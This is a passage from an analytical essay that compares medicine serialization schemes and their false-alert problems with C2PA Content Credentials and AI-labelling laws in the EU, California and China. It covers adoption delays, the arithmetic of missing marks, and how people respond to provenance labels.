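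German figures show a similar pattern. ABDA's *securPharm-System und Nutzung in Zahlen* (2026) reports 50 million transactions a week in 2025, which would mean 25,000 alerts a week even at the target rate. According to ABDA's *Faktenblatt Arzneimittelkontrollen Apotheken*, the pharmacists' drug commission received ten reports of suspected manipulation or falsification in all of 2024, when pharmacies dispensed about 1.4 billion packs.

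The system can still be useful when almost every alert is false, because the codes may be deterring forgers and leaving few fakes to find. But a slightly imperfect check for a rare event always produces mostly false alerts, and this affects how the people doing the checking behave.

### Why genuine packs fail

EMVO names three main causes. The first is mistakes in the data that companies upload. If a company forgets to upload a batch, every box in it fails wherever anyone scans it. According to the European Commission's *Minutes of the 38th Expert Group* (2023), alerts peaked that summer partly for this reason.

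The second cause is the scanner. A scanner set up for the wrong keyboard layout, for example, might turn a Z into a Y and send the repository a serial number that doesn't exist.

The third is double decommissioning, in which a pharmacy or hospital checks out a pack that somebody has already checked out. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Sérialisation encore trop de fausses alertes* reports that many French pharmacies checked out their own boxes twice, once on arrival and again when dispensing them. Mac Namee's *FMD in Ireland* describes pharmacies that run out of a medicine and borrow a pack from a hospital, which had decommissioned it on delivery, as hospitals may. The pharmacist gets an alert when scanning it out again. In spring 2023, packs already decommissioned elsewhere were the largest source of avoidable alerts in Irish community pharmacies.

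Decommissioning the same box twice by mistake looks the same in the repository as two boxes with one copied number. ABDA warns that the authorities regard such alerts as especially critical for this reason. The pharmacist can usually resolve the question by checking the pharmacy's own transaction history, which shows whether a colleague already scanned the box.

Forgers can also take advantage of false alarms. ABDA warns pharmacists about fakes with a code based on a real pack but slightly altered, so that the failed check looks like a technical fault and a careless pharmacy accepts the pack.

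### Alerts that pharmacists could ignore

By ABDA's figures, a German pharmacy dispenses about 84,000 packs a year on average, so even a small alert rate can disrupt its work. Rates vary a great deal between countries. Liechtenstein had the highest in EMVO's report of March 2024, and a French pharmacists' union put France's at 0.2–0.3% that December. Fimvo (2026), the body that runs the Finnish system, reports a record low of about 0.01% for 2025. For a busy pharmacy that scans 100,000 packs a year, the rates work out like this:

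| Alert rate | Alerts per year |
|---|---|
| 1.17% (Liechtenstein, early 2024) | 1,170 |
| 0.2–0.3% (France, late 2024) | 200–300 |
| 0.08% (EU system, December 2025) | 80 |
| 0.05% (target) | 50 |
| 0.01% (Finland, 2025) | 10 |

A pharmacy with three alerts a day can hardly investigate each one while patients wait. So when the scheme started in 2019, many countries let pharmacists dispense a pack that had raised an alert if they had carefully examined the packaging. EMVO promoted these "stabilisation periods" so that a missing upload would not leave patients without medicine, and then extended them several times.

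Ireland called its version "use and learn". Pharmacists had to scan each pack but could supply it whatever the result, according to the Irish Pharmacy Union's notice *FMD End of ‘Use & Learn’*. The authorities extended the period repeatedly in 2019, and gov.ie's *FMD use and learn period ends in Ireland May 2022* (2022) attributes the later delay partly to Covid-19 and Brexit. The period ended for pharmacies more than three years after the scheme began. In March 2024, six EU countries still allowed pharmacists to dispense packs that raised alerts. France still allowed this in February 2025.

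During such a period the scan protects patients only if the pharmacist can spot a fake by looking at the box. Careful copies like the falsified Ozempic would probably have passed.

Some pharmacists stopped scanning packs out. They told the Commission's consultants that the alerts caused delays, interrupted their work and annoyed patients. In September 2023, 26% of packs with safety features were not decommissioned when dispensed, which breaches EU law. By December 2025 this had fallen to about 10%.

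False alarms don't explain all of the gap. Hospitals complain that scanning single packs takes too long for the quantities they handle, and many don't take part. According to DGOS's *Données Sérialisation Février 2026* (2026), an email from the health ministry's hospital department, 93.7% of hospital pharmacies in mainland France were connected to the system in January 2026 but only 69.9% were active, slightly fewer than in October. Mac Namee found that Irish pharmacy staff sometimes scanned a pack in "verify" mode instead of "supply" mode, so they checked the number but never retired it.

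When a genuine box and its copy reach different pharmacies, the system raises an alert only if both pharmacies scan their box out. If each does so 74% of the time, independently of the other, the system detects 0.74 × 0.74, or about 55%, of such pairs. At 90% it detects 81%. A box that nobody scans out also keeps an active number, so a forger who finds the discarded carton has a code that still works.

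### How the alert rate fell

The rate in December 2025 was 56% lower than in January 2023, which implies a starting rate of about 0.18%. This is close to Mac Namee's figure of 0.17% for Europe in 2023. The improvement came mostly from removing ordinary mistakes, and the check stayed as strict as before.

In Ireland, Mac Namee's organisation watched for patterns in the alerts. When a batch failed in several pharmacies, it asked the manufacturer to correct the data, which usually happened very quickly. It worked with software suppliers until scanner faults had largely disappeared, and it sent pharmacies reference cards on the most common errors, such as scanning a borrowed pack. By 2023 the Irish rate had settled at about 0.05%, and in April 2023 60% of Irish pharmacies had no alerts.

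Other countries addressed specific causes of false alarms. France's national body told pharmacists to verify packs on delivery and decommission them only at the counter. In Germany, a pharmacy that decommissions a pack by mistake can reverse the entry within the ten-day limit, and the system then closes any double-scan alarms for that pack. EMVO agreed with Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Spain to test a list of the products the rules cover, because many other packs also carry square barcodes and staff scan them by habit.

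Experience with other pharmacy software suggests that such detailed work reduces false alarms. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts* reviews warnings about risky prescriptions. Researchers stopped one trial early because the software wrongly flagged medicines as unsafe in pregnancy and patients as pregnant. In another study, false warnings about patients with weak kidneys fell from 32% to 0.5% within a year, after designers gave each drug its own threshold.

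Countries disagreed about whether to reduce alerts before enforcing the rules or start enforcing first. Belgium, which quarantines every pack that raises an alert, required a low alert rate before enforcement. France's national body said the authorities would end the stabilisation period once alerts fell below a threshold. But pharmacists who can dispense a pack despite an alert have little reason to change the habits that cause alerts. In Ireland, the alert rate fell significantly and scanning increased after "use and learn" ended. This is some evidence for enforcing early, though the Irish body was also providing a lot of help at the time. In September 2023 the Commission told national authorities that it would no longer tolerate stabilisation periods.

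A low alert rate doesn't prove success, because a pharmacy that never scans a pack out never gets a double-scan alert. Ireland had a low alert rate but also, by European standards, a low rate of decommissioning. Finland's rate is more impressive because it is low enough for people to look into each alert. The country makes about 450,000 verifications on a typical weekday and gets only about 45 alerts.

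### The arithmetic of a missing mark

For media, the closest equivalent of a false alert is a hash that no longer matches because a platform has recompressed the picture. This happens so often that viewers would soon ignore a tool that warned about every mismatch. If tools show only high-confidence results, as Young and colleagues suggest, viewers see fewer false alarms but have to decide what it means when a tool shows nothing.

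A missing mark is easier to interpret on a medicine than on a photograph. The Regulation lists the exceptions, so anyone can find out whether a given product should have a code, but nobody has a list of which photographs should carry Content Credentials. ABDA can therefore tell pharmacists to suspect falsification when they can't check a pack that the law requires to be checkable. Even so, it warns that a forger may pass off a fake as an exempt import.

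How much a missing mark should count against a picture depends on two quantities. Let *f* be the share of fakes among all the pictures that a viewer meets, and assume that no fake carries a valid mark. Let *a* be the share of genuine pictures that arrive with one. The unmarked pictures then consist of all the fakes, *f*, and the genuine pictures without a mark, (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*). The chance that an unmarked picture is fake is the first group divided by both together:

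P(fake | no mark) = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*))

Suppose that 5% of pictures are fake. Out of 10,000 pictures, 500 are fake and 9,500 genuine, and the result depends on how many of the genuine ones are marked:

| Genuine pictures that arrive marked (*a*) | Genuine pictures without a mark | Fakes without a mark | Chance that an unmarked picture is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,405 | 500 | about 5% |
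| 50% | 4,750 | 500 | about 10% |
| 90% | 950 | 500 | about 34% |
| 99% | 95 | 500 | about 84% |
| 99.9% | about 10 | 500 | about 98% |

At 1% coverage, a missing mark gives the viewer almost no information. Even when 90% of genuine pictures are marked, an unmarked picture is still more likely to be genuine than fake. Unmarked genuine pictures become rarer than fakes only when coverage passes about 95%. A missing mark is therefore informative only when coverage is close to universal, and the threshold rises as fakes become rarer. If only 1% of pictures were fake, it would be about 99%.

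The same formula applies to the pharmacists' alerts if *a* is the share of genuine packs that pass the check, 99.92%. If one pack in a million were fake and every fake failed, a failed pack would have about a one in 800 chance of being fake. Refusing it is still sensible because the pharmacist can usually take another box from the shelf, whereas an editor who rejects the only photograph of an event has no replacement.

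The definition of *a* uses the word "arrive" because platforms often drop marks on upload, even if a camera signs every picture it takes. If every camera signed and half of the manifests reached the viewer, coverage would be 50% and an unmarked picture would have a 10% chance of being fake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as evidence when present and "silent when absent", which is about right for any coverage that seems likely soon.

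Coverage can also be high in one group and low in another. Suppose a news agency signs everything it publishes and its website preserves the manifests. A picture on that website without a mark would be suspicious, even if hardly anyone else signed anything. For a bystander's video from a cheap phone, *a* may be close to zero, and the missing mark means nothing. A viewer who applied the agency's standard to the bystander would reject a great deal of true footage, especially from people who can't afford a new phone or who removed the record because it could identify them.

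### How people read labels and blanks

Few viewers will do this calculation, so it matters how they react without it. Researchers have tested labels that confirm a picture's origin and labels that warn of AI, and people draw different conclusions depending on which kind is missing.

*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* reports an experiment with 6,114 people from the audiences of six major news sources in the United States, Britain and Norway. Each person judged six previews of news articles with pictures, which had either no C2PA label or a label with one of three levels of detail. People rated the pictures as significantly more transparent and credible when they had labels, and trusted the news source more. Kaptur's *Trust me, I'm a photograph*, an essay on a website about visual technology, calls this the largest published test of image provenance.

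Higher ratings for marked pictures show that a label helps the pictures that carry it. That is useful to a publisher, but a label that made people trust every marked picture more would also help anyone who got a mark onto a false one. The ratings also don't show whether people come to distrust unmarked pictures or merely don't give them the same extra trust.

An older experiment did include deceptive pictures. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), 595 people in the United States and Britain rated images and videos in an imitation Twitter feed, then rated the same feed again with provenance information added. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the information often made people doubt deceptive media, particularly when it revealed that someone had combined several pictures. But when people had reason to distrust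 the provenance information itself, some disbelieved honest media. As with a false alert, a fault in the record then counts against a genuine picture. Because everyone rated the feed twice, some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected and changed their answers to match.

AI labels work the other way round, marking synthetic pictures and leaving genuine ones unmarked. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, had 1,354 people judge whether news posts with pictures were true. The posts paired both true and false claims with both human-made and AI-generated pictures, so the team could measure side effects that earlier studies had missed.

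The labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI pictures, as lawmakers hope. But people also became more likely to believe false claims shown with unlabelled, human-made pictures, and more hesitant about true claims shown with labelled AI pictures. Overall, the labels made people worse at telling true claims from false ones, according to CISPA, the German research centre where several of the team work.

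The participants treated a statement about how a picture was made as a statement about whether the claim was true, even though a real photograph of an old flood can illustrate a false claim and an AI drawing can illustrate a true one. Psychologists had already found something similar with fact-checking: when platforms put warnings on some false posts, readers trust the remaining posts more because they assume somebody has checked them. This "implied truth effect" persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

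A missing AI label deserves little of this trust. Suppose again that 500 of 10,000 pictures are AI-made, and that platforms label 30% of them, as in Indicator's first audit. That leaves 350 AI-made pictures among the 9,850 without labels, so the chance that an unlabelled picture is AI-made falls only from 5% to about 3.6%. If platforms labelled 67%, the best score in the later audit, the chance would fall to 1.7%.

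Content Credentials are meant to carry both kinds of information, so a missing credential is ambiguous. Viewers who think of credentials as AI labels will be reassured by a picture without one, while those who think of them as proof of authenticity will be suspicious of it. The experiment with 1,354 people suggests that the first reading comes naturally, at least when the labels are about AI. That reading is more dangerous when the picture is an unlabelled fake, but the second harms honest photographers whose cameras don't add credentials.

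Before the survey, Höltervennhoff and colleagues held focus groups with 18 people from the United States and the EU. Participants saw wrong and missing labels as a major risk that could undermine trust in the whole system, although most still supported labelling.

### Genuine recordings dismissed as AI

People doubt genuine pictures even without any labels. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), participants mistook about one in five real images for AI. They did worse with AI images, recognising 58% of those showing everyday scenes and 40% of those showing special scenarios. Video is apparently harder. Viewers in *Synthetic Realities* (2026) correctly identified only 64% of authentic clips, which the researchers attribute to a tendency to doubt everything once people know that some clips may be AI-generated.

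At the rates found for everyday scenes, people would doubt about 290 of the 500 fakes and 1,900 of the 9,500 genuine pictures in the same set of 10,000. About 87% of the pictures they doubted would be genuine. Real viewers are probably less suspicious than participants told to look for fakes, so these numbers exaggerate the problem. Still, people seem to raise false alarms as a pharmacy scanner does, but at a rate more than a hundred times higher.

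Suspicion also depends on what people think they are looking at. The study of face evaluation describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read identical Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans. Being told that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles, and social media feeds now mix human and AI content in the same way.

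These doubts add to the liar's dividend, a term from the legal scholars Chesney and Citron. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) examines how it might work at the International Criminal Court. A commander who appears on video giving an unlawful order could say the voice was cloned. A state could call footage of mistreated detainees fabricated, and a militia leader could claim the file was planted. Such claims can help the defence even if the judges don't believe them, because an unproven objection takes almost no effort to make and may still force the prosecution to spend time and call expert witnesses.

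Widespread marking would make this defence much weaker against a marked recording and stronger against an unmarked one. If 99% of genuine footage carried marks, the commander's lawyer could point out, correctly, that most unmarked footage was fake. The argument would sound just as good if the witness had filmed a real crime on an old phone. Kaptur's essay makes this objection to relying on signatures alone, warning that in such a world "a great many true things can no longer be believed".

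Technical evidence also has limited influence on people who judge a recording by their politics. In March 2024 the presenter Jonny Gould shared what he alleged was a recording of General al-Burhan, Sudan's military leader, ordering soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Investigators at Beam Reports found that it was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed the comments on his post, and only 10.3% mentioned the use of AI. Most people who rejected the recording did so because it clashed with their political views, and they would have had the same reason to reject a genuine one. Some believed the audio but disputed the story around it. This is one post about one war, but it suggests that a provenance label would have changed few minds in that argument.

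### Proving that a file is genuine

The case for marking genuine media doesn't depend on what a missing mark means, because a mark that is present can be strong evidence that a picture is genuine even when hardly anyone uses the system. In the first row of the table, 1% of the 9,500 genuine pictures are marked, which is 95 pictures. If forgers get a valid mark onto one fake in 10,000, the 500 fakes add 0.05 marked pictures on average, so only about one marked picture in 1,900 is fake.

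A mark's value as evidence depends on how much rarer marks are on fakes than on genuine pictures. If forgers could get marks onto 1% of their fakes, there would be five marked fakes beside the 95 marked genuine pictures, and a marked picture would be as likely to be fake as any other. A flaw like Nikon's, or a certificate issuer that approves anyone who asks, therefore does far more damage than slow adoption.

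So a photographer benefits from signing her pictures even before anyone else does, provided that she keeps the original files. If a politician claims that her picture of him is AI-made, she can give a court or an editor the signed original, even if every copy on social media has lost its record. The other side can still argue that the scene was staged or the camera was faulty, but it can no longer object merely that AI could have made the picture.

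This helps only people who prepared for the dispute. A witness with an ordinary phone can't add a camera's signature afterwards. A time-stamp obtained the same evening would prove that the file existed by then, which rules out a later fabrication but not one made that afternoon. The witness can also take the video to a news organisation, which can interview her, compare the buildings with satellite pictures, look for other footage of the event, and then sign the file in its own name. Readers would then rely on the newsroom's checks, as a patient who buys a relabelled import relies on the importer's.

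## Legal duties, delays and costs of getting everyone to take part

A missing mark is weak evidence of a fake until nearly every genuine item carries one. The EU and the United States made participation compulsory for medicines, but each has needed about 14 years or more after passing its law to bring in the last participants, and the American effort isn't finished.

| | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
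| Law adopted | June 2011 | November 2013 |
| Original date for full use | February 2019 | November 2023 |
| Last to take part | Greece (2025) and Italy (2026) | Small pharmacies, now due in November 2027 |
| Time from law to last participant | About 15 years | 14 years |

### Why the drug laws took so long

The EU planned much of its delay. The 2011 Directive left the main design choices open, and the European Commission published its detailed rules only in February 2016. Companies then had three years to convert their packing lines and build the repositories.

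After the system started in February 2019, the delays came mostly from the pharmacies, hospitals and similar institutions that were supposed to scan packs. The European Commission reports that 3,967 pharmacies had still not connected to the system at the end of 2022. By March 2024 all but six pharmacies had connected, but more than one in ten hospitals and similar institutions still had not. Many that had connected didn't scan every pack, partly because of the false alarms.

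Greece and Italy were late for a different reason. They already had their own systems for numbering packs, so the law gave them six extra years to adapt. Belgium was also allowed the extra time but joined on the first day. According to Queirós, Greece joined in 2025 and Italy in 2026. An older system can therefore slow down a new one, as has happened with the older metadata field that Meta's image generator still uses.

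Another cause may have been that the people involved saw little need for the change. All the national authorities that answered the Commission's survey thought that their supply chain had been safe before the EU law, and so did the wholesalers and pharmacists. They may well have been right, but people who think so are unlikely to hurry to install a new system. Few of them would probably have joined a voluntary scheme.

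In the United States, the biggest delays came at the last step, when sellers had to exchange electronic records for each package. Many companies could not yet do this reliably, and the FDA didn't want to hold up medicines, so it first announced that it would not enforce the requirement for a year after November 2023. It then set separate deadlines of May 2025 for manufacturers, August 2025 for wholesalers, November 2025 for larger pharmacies and November 2026 for small ones.

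Pharmaceutical Commerce's *FDA Launches Small Dispenser Assessment, Grants DSCSA Exemptions* (2026) reports that FDA gave small pharmacies another year in August 2026 because they have fewer resources to build the systems they need. FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* says the extra time will let the agency finish an assessment of these pharmacies, publish the report for comment and hold a public meeting. Nearly 13 years after Congress passed the law, the agency was still sending out a survey to find out whether small pharmacies could follow it.

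The small-pharmacy exemption applies if the company that owns the pharmacy has at most 25 full-time pharmacists and technicians. It also covers the pharmacy's suppliers where necessary, and nobody has to tell the FDA that they are using it. An inspector who finds a pharmacy without package-level records therefore can't look up whether it is exempt, and can infer less from the missing records than if the duty applied to everyone.

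The American design is also harder to set up. Suppose ten wholesalers supply 1,000 pharmacies, and each pharmacy buys from three of them. In the EU, each business needs one connection to the national repository, for a total of 1,010. In the United States, each pharmacy has to exchange records with each of its suppliers, which requires 3,000 links, not counting links with manufacturers. If one side of a link isn't ready, the other side can't comply either.

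Content Credentials have the same weakness, because every program and website that handles a file must preserve its manifest. If photographs pass through four of them and each preserves the manifest 80% of the time, only about 41% (0.8^4) of the photographs arrive with it. Even if each preserves it 95% of the time, about a fifth of the photographs lose it.

### Who pays and who decides

Drug companies pay for the EU repositories, and the industry estimates that the system has cost them more than €1 billion. European pharmacies dispense 18 billion prescription medicines a year, so over ten years the cost comes to about half a cent per pack. Pharmacies and wholesalers pay for their own scanners and software.

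Manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacists run the system together, through a European organisation that operates the central hub and national bodies that operate the repositories. One advantage is that the people who have to use the system help to design it, but their interests differ. Manufacturers, for example, would like it to show where each pack is, which would also tell them more about their customers' business. The European Commission found that disagreements on the boards had made strategic decisions harder, and that there had been internal conflicts over how to use the data.

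The software companies work under service contracts that don't guarantee quick changes, and the Commission blames these commercial arrangements for delays in developing the system.

Splitting the system between countries also delays access to records. The Regulation entitles authorities to a full record of what happened to a pack, but in practice they can't immediately get the part held in another country. Investigators would need that part for a consignment like the falsified Ozempic, which crossed several borders.

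China's experience suggests that a system can fail completely if the company running it competes with the companies that have to use it. The Chinese drug regulator had been introducing electronic codes on medicine packs, with a database run by a company called CITIC 21CN. In 2014 the internet group Alibaba took control of the company, which became Alibaba Health. Alibaba also sold medicines online, so pharmacy chains now had to send their stock data to a competitor. One chain, Yangtianhe, sued the regulator in January 2016, and the regulator suspended the code requirement the next month.

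China later made tracing compulsory again but let companies choose which system to use. Since 2025 it has also been making health insurance payments depend on scanning the code, which gives pharmacies a reason to scan every pack even if they aren't worried about fakes. All 19 European authorities in the Commission's survey used their repositories for investigations, but only four used them for reimbursement.

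C2PA resembles the European arrangement more than the Chinese one, because many companies share control of the standard. It also avoids the problem that brought down the Chinese system, since tools can check signatures offline and no operator has to see the queries. A dispute is more likely over the trust list. Google and Sony both help steer the coalition and sell devices that sign pictures, so a rival manufacturer that failed to get its camera listed might reasonably ask who made the decision.

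### How far Content Credentials have spread without a legal duty

*The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, from the Content Authenticity Initiative, says that the group had more than 6,000 members at the end of 2025. This shows a lot of interest, but members don't have to make or use anything that signs pictures. The 54 products that had passed C2PA's conformance programme by May 2026 are a better measure of the number of trustworthy signers, though some only check credentials.

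The Initiative's two main examples of progress in 2025 are Google's Pixel 10 phone and Sony's PXW-Z300 video camera. The phone matters more for coverage because ordinary people take most pictures, and the Initiative says the Pixel 10 gave millions of people access to credentials. But people buy more than a billion smartphones a year, so one model can supply only a small fraction of new pictures.

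A phone maker also has less to gain from signing photos than a drug company has from serializing packs. A fake pack can take a sale from the real manufacturer, damage its name and leave it to deal with the patients. If somebody passes off an AI picture as a photograph, a phone maker loses nothing. Signing mostly benefits the public and photographers who have to prove a picture is real. News agencies have a strong reason to want signing cameras, but they buy far fewer cameras than the public buys phones.

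The Initiative writes that regulation sped up awareness and adoption in 2025 but didn't create the movement. Both claims are plausible. The technical work began years before the laws, but the laws will make companies with no particular interest in photography take part.

### What media law now requires

Most of the new laws deal with AI-made content, and only one duty falls on the makers of cameras and phones:

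| Law | Who must act | What they must do | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Companies that provide AI generators | Put a machine-readable mark on what the generator makes | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for generators already on the market |
| China's labelling measures | AI services and platforms | Add visible and hidden labels to AI content, and check uploads for them | 1 September 2025 |
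| California AI Transparency Act | Companies that provide AI generators | Embed a hidden mark and offer a free checking tool | 2 August 2026, widened on 30 September 2026 |
| California AB 853 | Websites that offer generators for download | Not knowingly offer one that doesn't mark its output | 1 January 2027 |
| California AB 2713 | Large platforms | Show records of origin, for AI and genuine content, and not knowingly remove them | 1 January 2027 |
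| California AB 853 | Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | Embed a hidden record of origin by default | 1 January 2028 |

The EU's rule requires a mark on synthetic audio, images, video and text. The mark must disclose that the content was artificially generated or manipulated, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The AI Act's preamble, which a California committee quotes in its analysis of a later bill, lets companies use watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proof of origin, fingerprints or a combination of these. It says the duty shouldn't cover AI that mainly helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user put in.

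In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which gave generators already on the market before 2 August four more months to comply. The European Commission had proposed six months, until 2 February 2027, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. New generators got no extra time. The amendment also lets the Commission's AI Office impose daily payments on companies it supervises directly if they refuse an investigation or ignore an order to correct something, and C2PA has no comparable power.

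The Commission published the code of practice on marking and labelling on 10 June 2026. It is voluntary, but Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance. AI companies had 53 days between the final code and the start of their legal duty, compared with the three years drug companies had between the detailed rules and the starting date. Software is quicker to change than a packing line, and AI companies had known about the duty since 2024. Still, marks will probably be inconsistent in the first months, as data were in the first years of drug scanning.

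A 2024 California law, SB 942, required large AI providers to put hidden marks in images, video and audio. The state delayed the law from January to August 2026 to match the EU's date, according to the National Law Review. Another law, SB 1000, amended it on 30 September 2026, a few weeks after SB 942 took effect. The most important of the changes listed in Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) is that the law now applies to every publicly available generator, not just those with more than a million monthly users. Providers must still embed the hidden mark, but they no longer have to offer users a visible label.

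The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), gives the argument for dropping the visible label. The bill's author worried that the label would make people assume unlabelled content was authentic, which is what Höltervennhoff and colleagues found in their experiment. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy objected that a visible label is the easiest way for consumers to see where content came from. China, by contrast, requires both visible and hidden labels and forbids people to maliciously remove or forge them.

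The same analysis describes an unexpected drawback of marking all AI output. People with conditions such as ALS, which can take away the ability to speak, use AI voices in daily life. Disability Rights California warned that a compulsory mark could misrepresent their own words as synthetic and reveal their disability. California has exempted such systems until 2029. Drug serialization needs no similar exemption because medicine packs have no privacy to protect.

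### Whether media law has the drug lesson backwards

Medicine law requires the makers of genuine drugs to mark their products, and they have good reason to comply because they could lose their licences. The EU's marking rule and most of California's and China's rules instead put the duty on the makers of synthetic content, but a person who wants to deceive can look for a generator that adds no mark.

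Someone who wants an unmarked AI picture can get around the law in several ways. He can download a generator whose code is public, delete the part that adds the mark and run it on his own computer. California's rule on download sites is meant to make this harder, but it applies only to sites that know the generator doesn't mark its output, and it doesn't remove copies that people already have. He can also use a service in a country without such a law, or generate the picture legally and then remove the mark.

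The comparison is slightly unfair to lawmakers, however, because the duty falls on the company that makes the tool, usually a legitimate business that authorities can identify and fine, rather than on the deceiver. A few companies make the most popular generators, so they are easier to regulate than the billions of people who take photographs, whom no authority could force to sign their pictures. Many deceivers are also lazy or in a hurry, so if the most convenient tools all add a durable mark, many fakes will carry one.

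The two kinds of duty also do different things, which is easiest to see with the earlier example of 10,000 pictures, 500 of them fake. Assume that every fake is made with AI, that nobody uses AI for honest pictures, and that each law gets marks onto 90% of the pictures it covers, with all the marks surviving:

| Which pictures the law marks | Pictures without a mark | Fakes among them | Chance that an unmarked picture is fake |
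|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made only | 9,550 | 50 | about 0.5% |
| Genuine only | 1,450 | 500 | about 34% |
| Both | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

Marking AI content makes an unmarked picture more likely to be genuine, but a photographer still can't prove that hers is, because it is one of 9,550 without a mark. Marking genuine content gives proof for 8,550 pictures but puts the 950 genuine pictures without a mark under heavy suspicion.

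With both laws in force, an unmarked picture is exactly as likely to be fake as it would be if no pictures were marked, because the laws take the same share of genuine and fake pictures out of the unmarked group. But viewers have to judge only 1,000 pictures on other evidence instead of 10,000.

The 50 unmarked fakes may do more harm than the 450 marked ones, because people who take trouble to avoid the mark probably have a stronger motive to deceive than people who forget about it. This is the best reason to think that marking AI content can't be enough. The duty is still worth keeping, because it costs little per picture and removes most of the careless fakes.

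The argument that the law is backwards therefore seems about half right. It fits the EU's and China's marking rules, which do nothing to help an honest photographer. It fits California's plan less well. The Assembly committee describes that plan as labelling all AI content "fake" and a significant portion of real content "real", and displaying both labels online.

### Putting the duty on device makers

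The billions of camera users are less of an obstacle if the duty falls on the companies that make their devices, which are the closest match to drug manufacturers. Queirós counts more than 1,800 connected drug companies or groups, representing over 3,000 holders of drug licences, and far fewer companies make most of the world's phones. If a device signs pictures by default, its owner doesn't have to do anything.

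The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) requires new devices from 2028 to embed, by default, a hidden record of the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date of the recording. This is an important step, but the final text is much weaker than earlier versions.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) describes the bill as it stood in July 2025, when the Consumer Technology Association and other industry groups opposed it. That version would have required device makers to explain the record to users at the first recording, show when a device was adding it, and let other companies' apps use the device's secure hardware to create it. It would also have covered web browsers and banned tools made mainly for removing the records. The law the governor signed that October contains none of these provisions.

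The app requirement may be the most serious loss. Many people take pictures inside a social media or messaging app instead of the phone's own camera app. The law still covers content that the device captures, but a record that an app writes without the secure hardware is easier to fake.

The remaining text also doesn't require anyone to sign the record. It requires a device to follow widely adopted specifications only where that is technically feasible. Cameras have long written their make, model and the time into each file as unsigned metadata, and a manufacturer might argue that this is enough. A court might disagree, because the law's purpose is to make content verifiable, but legislators could easily have required a digital signature, a term the law defines and uses elsewhere. The EU made much the same mistake with the medicine seal.

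Penalties are modest. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty and each day counts separately, so a company found to have committed one violation a day would pay about $1.8 million a year. A court might instead count each device or file as its own violation, which would make the total much higher.

Even a strict rule would take years to have its full effect, because it applies only to devices that the manufacturer first produces for sale from 2028. This probably means new models, so an older model could stay on sale without the record. Assuming, optimistically, that every phone sold from 2028 complies, 95% of phones would sign pictures after 3.8 years if all owners replaced theirs exactly every four years. If instead a random quarter of phones were replaced each year, some old ones would last much longer. The share that sign would be 1 − 0.75^*n* after *n* years, which is 68% after four years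 and reaches 95% only after more than ten.

Medicines had an easier transition. When the EU scheme began, pharmacies could keep selling packs that manufacturers had already released without a code until those packs expired, so after a few years none could legally be sold. Cameras and the unsigned pictures people took with them have no expiry date.

Some owners will also turn the record off, and the law should let them. A witness who films police violence may be safer if the file contains no information about the phone. If one genuine picture in ten were taken with the record off, at most 90% could carry a mark, even if every device complied. Drug law can require a code on every pack because a pack's serial number doesn't create this kind of danger.

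### Putting the duty on platforms

California's platform duty starts a year before its device duty. This order is sensible because signing more pictures is of little use if platforms keep removing the records. The original bill was stricter about what platforms had to show, and the state revised the platform section again in September 2026, before it took effect. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) has the current text.

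From January 2027, social networks, file-sharing sites, mass-messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users in the preceding year must check the content they distribute for records of its origin. They must tell users whether a record identifies a picture as AI-made or as taken by a camera, and let users inspect the details. Where technically feasible, they may not knowingly remove the record on upload or download. If they let people download the record, it must be in a form that can't easily be attached to a different picture.

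The change still allows ordinary users and small websites to delete a record, although Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) summarises it as "Prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark".

The ban on removal protects signatures and information about the device or program, but the law doesn't require platforms to display or keep personal information. A platform might therefore keep the record that a Sony camera took a genuine photograph but drop the name of the agency photographer who used it, though the name is often what makes the picture believable.

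A platform can also keep a record without keeping it valid. If it resizes a picture and leaves the old manifest in place, it may have met its duty, even though the copy will now fail the hash check. The law doesn't clearly require the platform to sign a new record for the resized copy, so how useful the duty is may depend on whether companies do it anyway.

Platforms may also challenge such duties in court. The Assembly committee notes that courts have blocked two earlier California laws on election deepfakes, one of which required platforms to remove or label content. A duty to pass on a factual record is probably easier to defend than a duty to judge whether a video is deceptive, because the platform doesn't have to decide what is true.

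Platforms are still the best place for the next duty, and probably better than devices. A rule for platforms would immediately help with pictures that are already signed, such as one from 2024, whereas a rule for new devices would affect only future pictures. But a platform can only preserve a record that somebody made. The medicines scheme similarly needed duties on both manufacturers and pharmacists, because a pharmacist can't check a pack that the manufacturer never numbered.

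## What lies outside the licensed supply chain

The duties on manufacturers and pharmacists protect people who get their medicines from a legal pharmacy, but the European Commission wrote in 2024 that authorities had detected most cases of falsification in the illegal supply chain, often in unauthorised online sales. National authorities thought the most likely targets were expensive drugs such as cancer injections and "lifestyle drugs" such as muscle-building steroids and sexual enhancers.

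### Parcels, seizures and a logo for websites

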